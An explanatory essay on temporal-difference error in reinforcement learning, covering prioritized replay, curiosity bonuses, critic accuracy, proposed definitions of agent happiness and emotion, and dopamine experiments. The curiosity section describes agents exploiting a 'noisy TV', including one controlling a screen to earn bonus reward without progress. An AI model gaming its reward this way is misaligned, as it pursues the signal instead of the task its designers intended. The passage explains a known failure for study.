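Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises with the other, because then no recording could be evidence for one over the other. Surprisal and the size of the error are indistinguishable when the agent's predictions follow a bell curve of fixed width. To separate them, an experimenter needs some outcomes that are more spread out than others, as with the coin toss and the deck of cards.

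### Replaying surprising memories

The best-known use of TD error as a measure of surprise is in experience replay, where an agent stores its transitions (each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and trains on them repeatedly. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen, sampled its stored transitions uniformly at random. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) instead favoured transitions with large TD errors. The ideal was to pick the transitions the agent could learn most from, but there was no direct measure of this, so the paper used the absolute TD error as a stand-in, describing it as how "surprising" a transition is.

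In one version of the method, the probability of replaying a memory is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.6. The small constant ε ensures that memories with no error can still be replayed, and new memories start at the highest priority so that the agent replays them soon. Schaul and colleagues first tested the method in a corridor where one wrong move ends the episode and only the far end gives a reward. With n states, random moves reach the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the stored memories included one success among many failures. Prioritised replay reduced the number of updates needed by orders of magnitude.

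On Atari, prioritized experience replay raised DQN's score in 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. For Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, the median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128%.

Li, Lu and Miao (2021), in *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay*, offered an explanation of why this works. They define the usefulness of a memory as the amount by which replaying it changes the estimated value of the best action. When the estimates are stored in a table, one replay changes one estimate by α|δ|, the learning rate times the size of the error, so the highest estimate in that state can't change by more than this. The size of the error therefore limits how useful a memory can be, but a memory with a large error may still be useless.

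Their example is a row of N squares with four possible moves in each and a reward at the eastern end. An agent that replays its memories at random needs about 4N² replays to learn to go east. Choosing the memory with the largest error reduces this to 4N, and choosing the most useful memory reduces it to N. For ten squares, that is 400, 40 and 10 replays. The agent that chooses by error wastes most of its replays on moves north and south, whose errors are as large as those of the moves east. In a maze, Li and colleagues likewise found many memories that had sizeable errors but were not useful, typically memories of actions the agent would not choose anyway.

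Suppose the agent's estimates for the two cues are 4 for A and 1 for B, the step size is 0.1, and the agent replays a win at B. The estimate for B rises to 1.9, but A is still the best option, so the memory has no usefulness. With a step size of 0.5, B's estimate would rise to 5.5. The definition would then give the memory a usefulness of 1.5, although it has led the agent to prefer the worse option. A weakness of the definition is that it relies on the agent's own estimates, so it counts a misleading memory as helpful.

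*Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) adds that a memory with a large error should get a low priority if the agent rarely needs information about that state.

### Noise that looks like something to learn

DQN's TD error subtracts Q(s,a), the estimate for the action taken, instead of V(s), which the formula above uses. This removes the advantage, so the error contains only luck and the critic's mistakes, and learning can reduce only the mistakes.

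For a single payment, the average squared TD error is the variance of the payment plus the square of the difference between the critic's estimate and the average payment. With an untrained critic, it is 0 + 16 = 16 at A and 9 + 1 = 10 at B. After learning, it is 0 at A and still 9 at B. An agent that prioritises large errors when choosing what to replay would then replay B almost exclusively, although it has nothing left to learn there.

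It could even unlearn the correct value of B, which is 1. Out of 100 visits to B, about ten are wins with an error of 9 and ninety are losses with an error of 1. If replay is proportional to the size of the error, each group has a total weight of 90, so half of the replays are wins. The estimate for B would climb from 1 and settle at 2.5, where the errors in the replayed memories cancel out. Schaul and colleagues correct for this bias by shrinking the updates from memories that are replayed too often, and they apply the full correction by the end of training.

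They also warned that the absolute error is a poor guide when some outcomes are impossible to predict. As an alternative, they measured how much a memory's error had fallen since its last replay. This did no better in preliminary tests, perhaps because their games involved little chance. They tried giving positive errors priority over negative ones of the same size, but the results were inconclusive.

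Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this problem in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, using a task with five options that each gave an average reward of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. An agent that prioritized replay by absolute temporal-difference error replayed the noisy options too often and learned the averages more slowly than one that counted how often it had replayed each option. In a grid with noisy rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, the error-based agent kept replaying the noisy squares.

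To fix this, they estimate the two parts separately. They train ten predictors on different subsets of the memories, each of which outputs a distribution of possible returns. The predictors' disagreement and their distance from the target indicate how much the agent could still learn, while the spread of the averaged distribution indicates noise. A memory's priority is ½ log(1 + learnable part / noise). Across 57 Atari games, the median score was higher than that of an otherwise identical agent that prioritized memories by TD error. Scores were averaged over only three runs per game, and the new method did slightly worse in a few games, including Breakout.

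Noise is probably only part of the problem. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) removed most of it another way, by training a second estimator to predict the average TD error for each state and action. This helped in a noisy forecasting task. But when agents had to learn how to act, none of the prioritised methods consistently beat uniform replay, with or without the averaging. One likely cause is that a neural network generalises. If it trains repeatedly on the one rewarding step, its estimates for neighbouring states rise too high, which creates new errors and leads to still more replay.

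These experiments used small tasks, so they don't contradict the Atari gains. But they suggest that a large error is an unreliable sign of how much an agent can learn, and some later methods don't treat it as one. For example, the method in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) sends memories with large errors to the critic and those with small errors to the actor, to keep the policy's updates stable.

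### When surprise is the reward

Some designers use surprise about observations as a reward, called a curiosity bonus. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict features of the next observation and rewarded the agent with the surprisal of what it saw. They assumed a bell curve of fixed width, so in practice the bonus was the squared prediction error. The agents received no other reward in any of the 54 environments, and no signal that a game had ended.

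The curious agents scored more points than a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used. In Breakout, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, while losing every life restores the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, exploring had little to do with scoring, and curious agents could do worse than random ones.

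Random noise attracts such agents because no amount of learning makes it predictable. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would stay interested in them forever. The standard version of the problem is the "noisy TV", which *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes as a screen that shows a new random image each time the agent takes a particular action. Prediction error falls elsewhere as the agent explores but stays high at the screen, so the agent earns the most reward by watching it.

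The noisy TV also shows that surprise about observations can stay high after surprise about reward has fallen to zero. Suppose the screen picks among 1,024 equally likely images. Even a perfect model of the screen gives each image a surprisal of 10 bits, so the agent gets a bonus of 10 at every step, whichever image appears. With γ = 0.9, the value of watching forever is 100. Once the critic has learned this, the TD error is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0. Strong activity in this agent at the screen could therefore represent surprise about the image or the high value of watching, but not surprise about reward.

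One solution is to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can affect. This works for the leaves, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that it fails if the agent can control the source of the noise, as with a TV remote. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this by putting a screen that the agent controlled in a maze, which let the agent earn rewards without making progress.

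Another solution, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. In principle, noise then produces no reward, because predictions of it don't improve. But improvement is hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several bonuses on a grid in which some squares were random. Rewarding the raw error failed completely. Rewarding the drop in error after a single update gave spurious rewards on the random squares, because the error can fall by chance on one sample. This could leave the agent doing worse than one that moved at random.

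### A small error does not mean accurate values

Large TD errors can persist after a critic has learned everything, and small ones don't show that its estimates are accurate. If e(s) is the critic's error in valuing state s, these errors enter the TD error as γe(s′) − e(s), so errors in the same direction at successive states largely cancel. In the earlier case where a designer subtracted 20 from every reward, the critic's old estimates were 200 too high everywhere, but each TD error was only 20 lower than before.

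Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that temporal-difference error can be a misleading guide to how accurate a critic's value estimates are. With γ = 0.99, a critic whose estimates are all 100 too high has an average temporal-difference error of size 1, about the same as a critic whose estimates are off by only 1, up or down at random. In general, an average temporal-difference error of this size is compatible with estimates that are off by anything from about 0.5 to 100.

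These limits apply when the data cover every relevant step. If a step is missing, a critic can have zero TD error while its values are wrong by any amount. Suppose rewards are always zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the data contain only the step from a first state to a second. A critic that values the first state at 99 and the second at 100 has a TD error of 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0, although both true values are zero.

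Fujimoto and colleagues then compared two ways of training a critic on recorded movements of simulated robots. The tasks involved no chance and the policy was fixed, so the TD error came only from the critic's mistakes. The first method minimizes the squared TD error by adjusting both estimates in the formula. The second holds the later estimate fixed for a while and moves only the earlier one towards it. On a humanoid robot, with the noisiest data, the mean squared TD error was 0.07 for the first method and 484 for the second. But the first method's values were off by 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for the second.

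When the data came from the policy under evaluation and the critics had all been trained by the same method, critics with smaller TD errors tended to have more accurate values. A falling TD error can therefore be a sign of progress within one type of training, but it isn't a fair way to rank critics trained by different methods.

### Two definitions, two numbers

In all of these results, the TD error is the target minus the prediction, which Rojas and Lee call the explicit TD error. Their implicit TD error is the change in the prediction divided by the step size. The two no longer match once a neural network stores the values.

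Rojas and Lee measured the gap between the two over four runs per condition. On the pendulum, they compared a linear estimator that learned from one experience at a time with a network with two hidden layers that learned from batches of 32. On Breakout, they compared networks with about 0.4 million and 6.7 million weights. They attribute the larger gap in the more complex estimators to nonlinearity, but the design doesn't isolate its effect. The pendulum conditions also differed in their use of batches, which they show can widen the gap, and the two Breakout networks differed in width but not in number of layers.

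The choice matters most in methods that maximise the average reward per step. These keep a running estimate of that average, R̄, and subtract it from each reward:

δ = r − R̄ + max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

Here η sets how fast R̄ moves relative to the values. In a table, αδ is exactly the change in one value estimate, so R̄ always moves by η times that change. The convergence proof relies on this relationship, which no longer holds when R̄ is updated with the explicit TD error in a network. Each update then adds a small discrepancy to R̄, and R̄ is used to compute the next TD error, so the discrepancies can build up.

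Rojas and Lee tested this on Breakout with starting guesses for R̄ of −0.25, 0 and 0.25. With the explicit error, R̄ could diverge. The implicit error kept R̄ more stable, and agents that used it scored much higher. The difference was smaller in other tests. In Pong, with a related method that also discounts future rewards, the implicit error gave better scores, but the explicit error was also stable. In an actor–critic method that controlled a simulated running robot, the implicit error was only a slightly better estimate of the advantage.

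The two definitions also correspond to different ideas of surprise. The explicit error measures how far an outcome departed from the forecast. The implicit error measures how much the forecast then changed, which is similar to defining surprise as a change in belief. In a network, the forecast for one experience can change because of another. If two experiences in a batch share features and only one has an explicit error, the update changes the estimates for both, so the other has an implicit error even though its outcome matched the forecast exactly.

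Once training ends, the weights stop changing and the implicit error is zero for every event. If activity in a trained network resembles a prediction error, as researchers have reported for neurons in language models, it can therefore only correspond to the explicit kind.

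## Is prediction error a measure of how well an agent is doing?

A positive TD error means that events turned out better than the critic predicted. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) proposed that the TD error is the agent's happiness, so an agent is happy at a given step if the error is positive and unhappy if it is negative. They did not address whether any agent consciously feels this happiness.

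The definition fits some facts about human moods. It works less well as a measure of how well an agent is doing, because an agent with excellent prospects has no TD error if it has predicted them correctly.

### Four requirements

Daswani and Leike started from four properties that a measure of happiness should have.

| Requirement | What it demands | Does the TD error meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, makes no difference. | Partly. The sign stays the same once the critic has adjusted, but multiplication changes the size. |
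| Subjectivity | Happiness depends only on information the agent has. | Yes. It needs only the reward and the agent's own value estimates. |
| Commensurability | We can tell which of two agents is happier. | No. Only the signs are comparable. |
| Agreement | The measure matches data on human happiness. | Unclear. |

Daswani and Leike equate reward with pleasure, and they reject it as a definition of happiness because it fails the scaling requirement.

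They also suggest a partial remedy for the problem that different agents' happiness can't be measured on a common scale. Agent A can use its own value estimates to work out how happy it would be if it had agent B's experiences, much as people imagine themselves in someone else's situation. But A and B may have different expectations, so each could conclude that the other is happier.

### Payout, good news, luck and pessimism

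The TD error can be split into two parts, where E stands for what the agent itself expected:

δ = (r − E[r]) + γ(V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

Daswani and Leike call the first bracket the payout and the second the good news. In the two-cue example, the +1.5 at cue A is all good news, and the +9 when B yields a reward is all payout. In their own example, Mary, a relaxed flyer, gets a free drink just before the pilot announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

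An agent can therefore be unhappy even as its rewards rise. In another example from the same paper, Alice joins the trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure but does lasting harm. Each pleasant injection is evidence that she is getting the drug rather than the placebo, and so that she is being harmed.

Payout and good news can each come from luck or from pessimism. Luck is how much an outcome beats its true average. That average covers the agent's possible actions as well as chance events, so luck includes the advantage of the chosen action, which Pan and Schölkopf call skill. Pessimism is how much the true average beats what the agent expected. If Mary had been sure that the plane would crash, the engine failure would barely have changed her expectations, and she would have been happy about the drink.

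### Why a well-informed agent has zero happiness on average

An agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero in every state. Its critic's value estimates are exact, so there is no pessimism, and good and bad luck cancel out on average. If neither the world nor the policy involves chance, every TD error is zero.

The result is different for an off-policy learner, which learns the values of one policy while following another. Q-learning, for example, estimates the values of the best policy even while the agent takes random actions to explore. Daswani and Leike prove that once these estimates are correct, the agent's expected happiness is never positive, because no behaviour can do better on average than the best policy.

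Suppose an agent chooses cue A 90% of the time and cue B 10% of the time. An off-policy critic values the start state at 4, the value of always choosing A. The TD error is 0 when the agent chooses A and −3 when it chooses B, for an average of −0.3. An on-policy critic estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, so it values the start state at 3.7. Its errors are +0.3 for A and −2.7 for B, which average zero over the agent's choices.

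Daswani and Leike conclude that SARSA, a common on-policy method, is happier on average than Q-learning. But the two agents in this example make the same choices, earn the same rewards, and differ only in the forecast their critics use, so it is hard to see how one could be doing worse than the other.

### Can an agent that always succeeds be neither well nor badly off?

Another of Daswani and Leike's examples has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the second state for a reward of −1. In the second state, it can collect 2 at every step. An agent that starts out slightly pessimistic about moving never tries it, while a slightly optimistic one moves, has one bad step, and then has a run of positive TD errors that shrink as it learns.

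They use the example to show that pessimism doesn't always make an agent happier. It is also a good test of the definition. Here are the two agents once their critics have finished learning, with the original rewards and with 3 subtracted from every reward:

| Measure | Stays, original rewards | Has moved, original rewards | Stays, lowered rewards | Has moved, lowered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
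| Reward per step | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Value | 0 | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| TD error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that moved is better off in both reward and value, under either set of rewards, but the signs of these quantities depend on an arbitrary zero point. The sign of the TD error does not, but the TD error doesn't distinguish between the agents. If the original reward of 2 fell to 1.9, the agent that moved would have a TD error of −0.1 and count as unhappy, while the agent earning nothing would not.

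Adding up the errors over time doesn't help. While the second agent learns that its new state is worth 4, its TD errors there sum to about 4 divided by the step size, which is 40 for a step size of 0.1 and 400 for 0.01. The slower learner would count as ten times happier although the rewards are the same. Daswani and Leike describe a more extreme case, in which an agent's estimates stay fixed below the worst possible return. That agent counts as happy at every step but takes no sensible actions.

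They accept that steady success brings no happiness, and compare this to the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to return to their usual mood after good or bad events. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites similar evidence, including a 1978 finding that lottery winners were not generally happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. This evidence supports the TD error as a model of mood. But a lottery winner who has got used to the money is still rich, so a person's mood may not reflect how well they are doing.

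### Do people's moods follow prediction errors?

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. They earned £28.51 on average, but their happiness didn't increase over the session. The ratings were better explained by a weighted sum of recent events:

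happiness = w₀ + w₁(certain rewards) + w₂(expected values of chosen gambles) + w₃(prediction errors)

Older events counted for less. For a typical participant, £1 received five trials earlier had 8% of the effect of £1 just received. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. Rutledge and colleagues concluded that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going.

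The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. A separate experiment with 21 people tested the components of the prediction error separately. Happiness rose with the reward and fell with the amount expected when the outcome appeared, as it should if happiness depends on the error. A preregistered replication in 2021 mostly confirmed the original results, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

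The positive weight on expected values fits either explanation, because when a good gamble appears, it raises the person's value estimate and also produces a positive TD error.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the phone data after excluding 762 people whose ratings never changed. They assumed people expect future trials to pay the average of past ones, and fitted one number per person for how quickly the effect of past events fades. The predictions had a mean correlation of 0.56 with reported happiness, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' model and 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards.

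Daswani and Leike call this result inconclusive. The average trial was worth only 5.5 points, while a single trial could bring a gain or loss of up to 220, so expectations were close to zero and the TD error was almost the same as the reward. Giving losses more weight than gains raised their model's correlation to 0.60, but they didn't report the same adjustment for the reward-only model.

A later experiment separated errors about winning from errors about reward more cleanly. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. Each car offered a random prize unrelated to its chance of winning. Suppose a car wins when the player thought it had an 80% chance. The error about winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 whatever the prize, while the error about reward is 2 for a prize of 10 points and 18 for a prize of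 90.

Happiness followed the prediction error about winning more closely than the one about reward. Players needed to learn how often each car won, but the size of past prizes did not help them make future choices. Mood in this task therefore depended on a prediction error, but not the one used in Daswani and Leike's definition.

Other studies disagree about whether prediction errors matter at all. *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning* tested how good people felt when cues predicted outcomes. A fully learned cue still has value but no longer causes any update. Across three studies, feelings followed value rather than updates. More optimistic expectations could also make people feel better about the outcome, even though they lower the prediction error.

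*Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* reached the opposite conclusion. It modified a perceptual task from earlier research, which had found that mood depended on how easy people expected a trial to be and how easy it actually was. When the analysis included prediction errors about whole blocks of trials as well as single trials, only prediction errors had a noticeable effect on mood.

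In *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, Parr (2026) proposes that feelings represent value relative to a reference point. This could reconcile some of the results, depending on where the reference point is. If the reference point is the person's latest forecast, relative value is much the same as a prediction error. If it stays fixed while the forecast rises, steady success can keep feeling good.

### Which signal is the emotion?

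In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) extends the idea from happiness to emotions in general. He proposes that joy and distress are positive and negative TD errors, while hope and fear are TD errors that arise when someone imagines a possible future. His example is his six-year-old son standing at the edge of a ravine. The boy isn't afraid, because he doesn't imagine falling. His mother does, and her fear is the sharp drop in value that she simulates. An agent therefore needs a model of its world to feel hope or fear, but not to feel joy or distress.

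Broekens does not count surprise as an emotion, because an event can be unexpected without being good or bad. He also does not count pain, which he treats as part of the reward.

Designers of emotional robots and simulated agents have chosen other signals. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes methods that derive emotion from bodily needs such as energy level, from assessments of events such as their novelty, or from fixed links to the senses. Others use value, TD error, average reward or the reward itself. In a 1982 system, an emotion was the total reward expected from an action. In a later one, fear of a place was the lowest value the agent had ever assigned to an action there, so the fear persisted even if the agent's estimates later rose.

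The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent how good or bad something is for the organism, and rejects the view that they are commands such as "more of this!". On his account, these feelings are closer to value than to TD error, since something can be good for an organism even when the organism fully expects it.

### Agents that are harder to please

*Subjective functions* takes the gambling results as evidence that people value prediction errors for their own sake. This goes beyond the data, which show that people feel better after positive errors but not that they seek them out. A designer can still build expectations into the reward and observe the effect.

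Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, trained simulated agents to find food on a grid using a "subjective" reward:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s,a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

The second term compares the reward with what the agent expected from the action, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights that maximized the agent's total original reward, r. On a 7 × 7 grid with food in a fixed place, the best agent that used only the aspiration term earned an average of 2,097 over its lifetime, compared with 1,322 for the best agent trained on r alone. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, the best agent that combined expectation and aspiration earned 2,846, compared with 840 for the standard agent.

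They explain the improvement with a row of four squares that has food at the far end. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives a subjective reward of −0.95, so its estimated value soon falls below zero. Unvisited squares still have an estimate of zero, so the agent tries them next and quickly reaches the food. The standard agent gets 0 from every empty square and has to find the food by chance.

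Dubey and colleagues treat subjective reward as a simple stand-in for happiness, so they describe the faster learners as less happy. An aspiration level of −0.1 has the opposite effect, because every empty square then gives +0.1 and the agent will probably never find the food.

Subtracting an aspiration level ρ shifts the reward by a constant, which changes neither the best behaviour in a continuing task nor the TD errors of a critic that has finished learning. Under Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness, an agent with a high aspiration level would be unhappier at first, while its value estimates were too high, but not once they were accurate. The claim that dissatisfied agents perform better depends on which signal we call happiness.

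### From function to feeling

Even if a signal functions like an emotion, the agent may not feel anything. Broekens says that machines using reinforcement learning simulate emotions without having them, just as a weather simulation doesn't produce rain. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) sets out three conditions under which a positive TD error could feel like whatever people experience when their dopamine rises. The TD error would have to play the same role in the agent as dopamine does in the brain, the agent would have to be conscious, and similar mental states would have to produce similar experiences.

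The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* (2026), asks what a state would need, apart from consciousness, to feel good or bad. Research on *functional welfare* in language models, such as *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), also separates welfare-like states from consciousness. Butlin suggests that the state must pick out something, such as a current action or an imagined situation, and motivate behaviour that amounts to judging it good or bad. For example, the pain of touching a bruise makes a person stop touching it. By contrast, when someone turns left at a junction purely out of habit, seeing the junction causes the turn without any judgement of the junction. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking rather than cause actions directly.

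He then applies these conditions to several systems:

| System | Butlin's verdict |
|---|---|
| A network whose weights change after each reward | The reward comes after the forward pass, the network's run from input to output, so it can't affect how the network processed that input. It therefore doesn't give rise to an experience of the input as good or bad. |
| Algorithm distillation, in which a network receives past observations, actions and rewards as input | The argument about timing doesn't apply, because an earlier reward can affect how the network processes what comes next. |
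| The value network in the Go program AlphaGo | A candidate. It evaluates possible future positions, and its estimates affect which moves the program is likely to make. |
| DQN's action values | More like feelings of motivation, because they are the result of the evaluation and not an input to further thinking. |

The first verdict depends on the assumption that any experience would have to arise during a forward pass. The verdict on DQN depends largely on the tentative condition about further thinking. AlphaGo's value network can meet the conditions during an ordinary game, with no reward and no learning, so Butlin sees no reason to think that ongoing reinforcement learning is necessary.

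The TD error meets some of these conditions, since it concerns what the agent has just done and makes the agent more or less likely to do it again. But in standard training, the learning procedure computes it outside the policy network, after the network has acted. The TD error is therefore a candidate only if we count that procedure as part of the agent. Daswani and Leike's definition has a similar limit, because it defines an agent as a policy plus a value estimator (the critic). If developers discard the critic after training, the remaining network's happiness is undefined rather than zero.

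## Which experiments can tell value, preference and surprise apart?

A signal that is stronger at cue A than at cue B could represent value, preference or signed surprise about reward. To find out which, an experimenter has to change one while holding the others constant. Neuroscientists and psychologists developed most of these tests in animals, and many carry over to artificial networks.

### Six manipulations

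The table shows what each interpretation predicts for an agent that has finished learning about the two cues. Cue A always gives a reward of 4, cue B gives an average reward of 1, and the cue is chosen at random unless noted otherwise.

| Manipulation | Value | Preference | Signed surprise about reward | Surprise about observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 8 half the time instead of 4 every time, and the agent learns this | Still 4 at the cue | The same, unless the agent cares about risk | The same at the cue, then +4 or −4 at the payment instead of 0 | 1 bit at the payment instead of 0 |
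| A's payment fails to arrive | Falls from 4 to 0, as it does after a payment | Still favours A | −4 | High |
| Only A appears, until the agent expects both the cue and the payment | Still 4 at the cue | Still favours A | 0 at both | 0 at both |
| A pays in a different form that the agent knows is worth the same | No change | No change | 0 | High at first |
| A's payment becomes worthless after training, and A then appears without it (devaluation) | Falls to 0 if the agent works it out afresh, stays at 4 if it relies on a stored estimate | Follows what the agent now chooses | At the cue, falls from +1.5 to −0.5 if value falls, otherwise stays at +1.5 | No change at the cue |
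| The agent chooses between A and B | 4 for A and 1 for B, whichever it takes | Higher for the one it takes | 0 if it takes A as usual, −3 if it takes B | High only if the offer or the choice is unusual |

A missing payment should also raise unsigned surprise about reward. No single manipulation separates all the readings.

A devaluation experiment has three stages. An animal first learns that a cue or lever leads to a particular food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing in a separate setting, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. Finally, the animal meets the cue or lever again but gets no food, so it can't learn during the test that the food has lost its appeal. If the animal loses interest at once, it must have combined its knowledge of what the cue or lever leads to with what that food is now worth. If it carries on as before, it is relying on a value or habit stored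 during training.

*Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) gives an example in which food becomes more valuable because an animal is hungry. If the animal plans its way through a maze, it will value the routes to food more, even if it has never taken them while hungry. A standard temporal difference learner would first have to experience each place while hungry. People seem to use both methods. In a task with two successive choices, their behaviour and the activity in their striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected a mixture of stored and newly computed values.

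A signal that stays high after devaluation may therefore still represent an outdated value. The experimenter also has to record what the agent chooses, because if the agent switches to B while the signal is still higher for A, the signal doesn't represent preference.

### Dopamine and the missing juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares the TD error with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, brain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on instead. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the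 light.

Signed surprise about reward fits all of these results. The burst at the light could represent value, but value should then stay high until the juice arrives. Unsigned surprise doesn't fit because it should rise when the juice is missing.

The neurons responded the same way to apple and juice, so you couldn't tell from their firing which reward the monkey received. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the burst. New stimuli that caught the monkey's attention did, but usually only the first few times they were presented. The TD error doesn't predict this unless novelty counts as a reward. Each kind of response appeared in 55% to 80% of the neurons.

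### Teleporting mice

Later studies found that dopamine in the striatum can rise steadily for several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Value also rises on the way to a reward, and some researchers concluded that dopamine represents it. The TD error can rise too. Before the reward arrives, it is roughly the change in value from one moment to the next, so it grows when value rises by larger and larger steps. If the value estimates at four successive positions are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and γ is close to 1, the errors between them are about 1, 2 and 4.

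Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, separated the two in virtual reality. Each mouse stood on a wheel with its head held still while a corridor moved past at a constant speed, whether or not the mouse ran. The mouse received water near the end of the corridor. On some trials the experimenters changed how the scene moved.

| Change | If dopamine represents value | If dopamine represents TD error | Result |
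|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to a point 70% of the way along, from nearby or from further back | Rises to the same level after either jump and stays up | Spikes briefly, more after a longer jump | Spikes 2.25 times as high as the normal peak after the long jump and 1.35 times after the short one |
| Scene freezes at that point for 5 seconds | Stays level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline, then spiked when the scene moved again |
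| Scene moves at double or half speed | Reaches the same peak | Peaks higher at higher speed | Higher when fast, lower when slow |

The freeze is the weakest of these tests, because a mouse that thought the trial was over would also lower its value estimate. Startle alone is an unlikely explanation for the spikes after the jumps, because they were larger when the reward was larger, and mice that had not learned to expect a reward showed no such response. A model based on value and a model based on TD error fitted the recordings from ordinary trials equally well, and only the altered trials distinguished between them.

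A critic that had finished learning in a perfectly predictable corridor would make no prediction errors along the way, so the steady rise still needs an explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the rise depends on how certain the animal is of its distance from the reward. A mouse in the corridor keeps getting information about its position, whereas an animal that has to judge a delay by time alone becomes less certain as it waits. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports a steady rise in a similar virtual corridor, but only when the gaps between trials were short.

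### Switching dopamine on and off

Recordings can't show what dopamine does, so other researchers have used *optogenetics*, in which light activates or silences genetically modified neurons. Several of their experiments rely on blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound added to the light before the same food, because it already expects the food.

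Starkweather and Uchida describe an experiment in which activating dopamine neurons at the moment of reward removed this block. The animals learned about the added cue, as expected if the stimulation acted as a positive prediction error.

Maes and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons' response to a cue represents value or prediction error. Animals first learned that a cue predicted a reward. The experimenters then inserted a new cue between the old cue and the reward, and silenced dopamine neurons when the old cue began. If dopamine carried the old cue's value, silencing it would remove the prediction of reward, so the reward would be surprising again and the animals would learn about the new cue. If dopamine carried only an error, the prediction would survive and block that learning. The animals' behaviour fitted the error account best. But the silencing was brief, so a value signal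 could have recovered afterwards, and the experimenters did not record the neurons to check.

### Surprise without reward

Some dopamine responses seem to reflect what the animal observed rather than what it was worth. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that learned links between neutral cues and links between cues and rewards. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum followed errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the rewards.

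Kutlu et al. (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, a part of the striatum, and that this response tracked how the mice got used to the stimuli. Artificially changing the response while the mice were getting used to a stimulus also changed how well they later learned about it. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* instead places the novelty response in the rear of the striatum and argues that dopamine in the lower part, which includes the nucleus accumbens, signals only errors in predicting reward. Where dopamine is recorded may therefore affect which interpretation the results support.

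The earlier finding that apple and juice produce the same response may also be incomplete. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that activity across a group of neurons can carry information about what was unexpected. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue after the reward. Silencing dopamine neurons between the two prevented the animals from learning about that particular reward. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal.

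### Does the brain look backwards from rewards?

Other readings than those in the table are possible. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that when an animal receives a reward, it looks back for the cause. It tracks what fraction of rewards came after the cue, instead of what fraction of cues led to a reward. If every cue leads to a reward but half of all rewards arrive without a cue, the first fraction is 50% and the second is 100%. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

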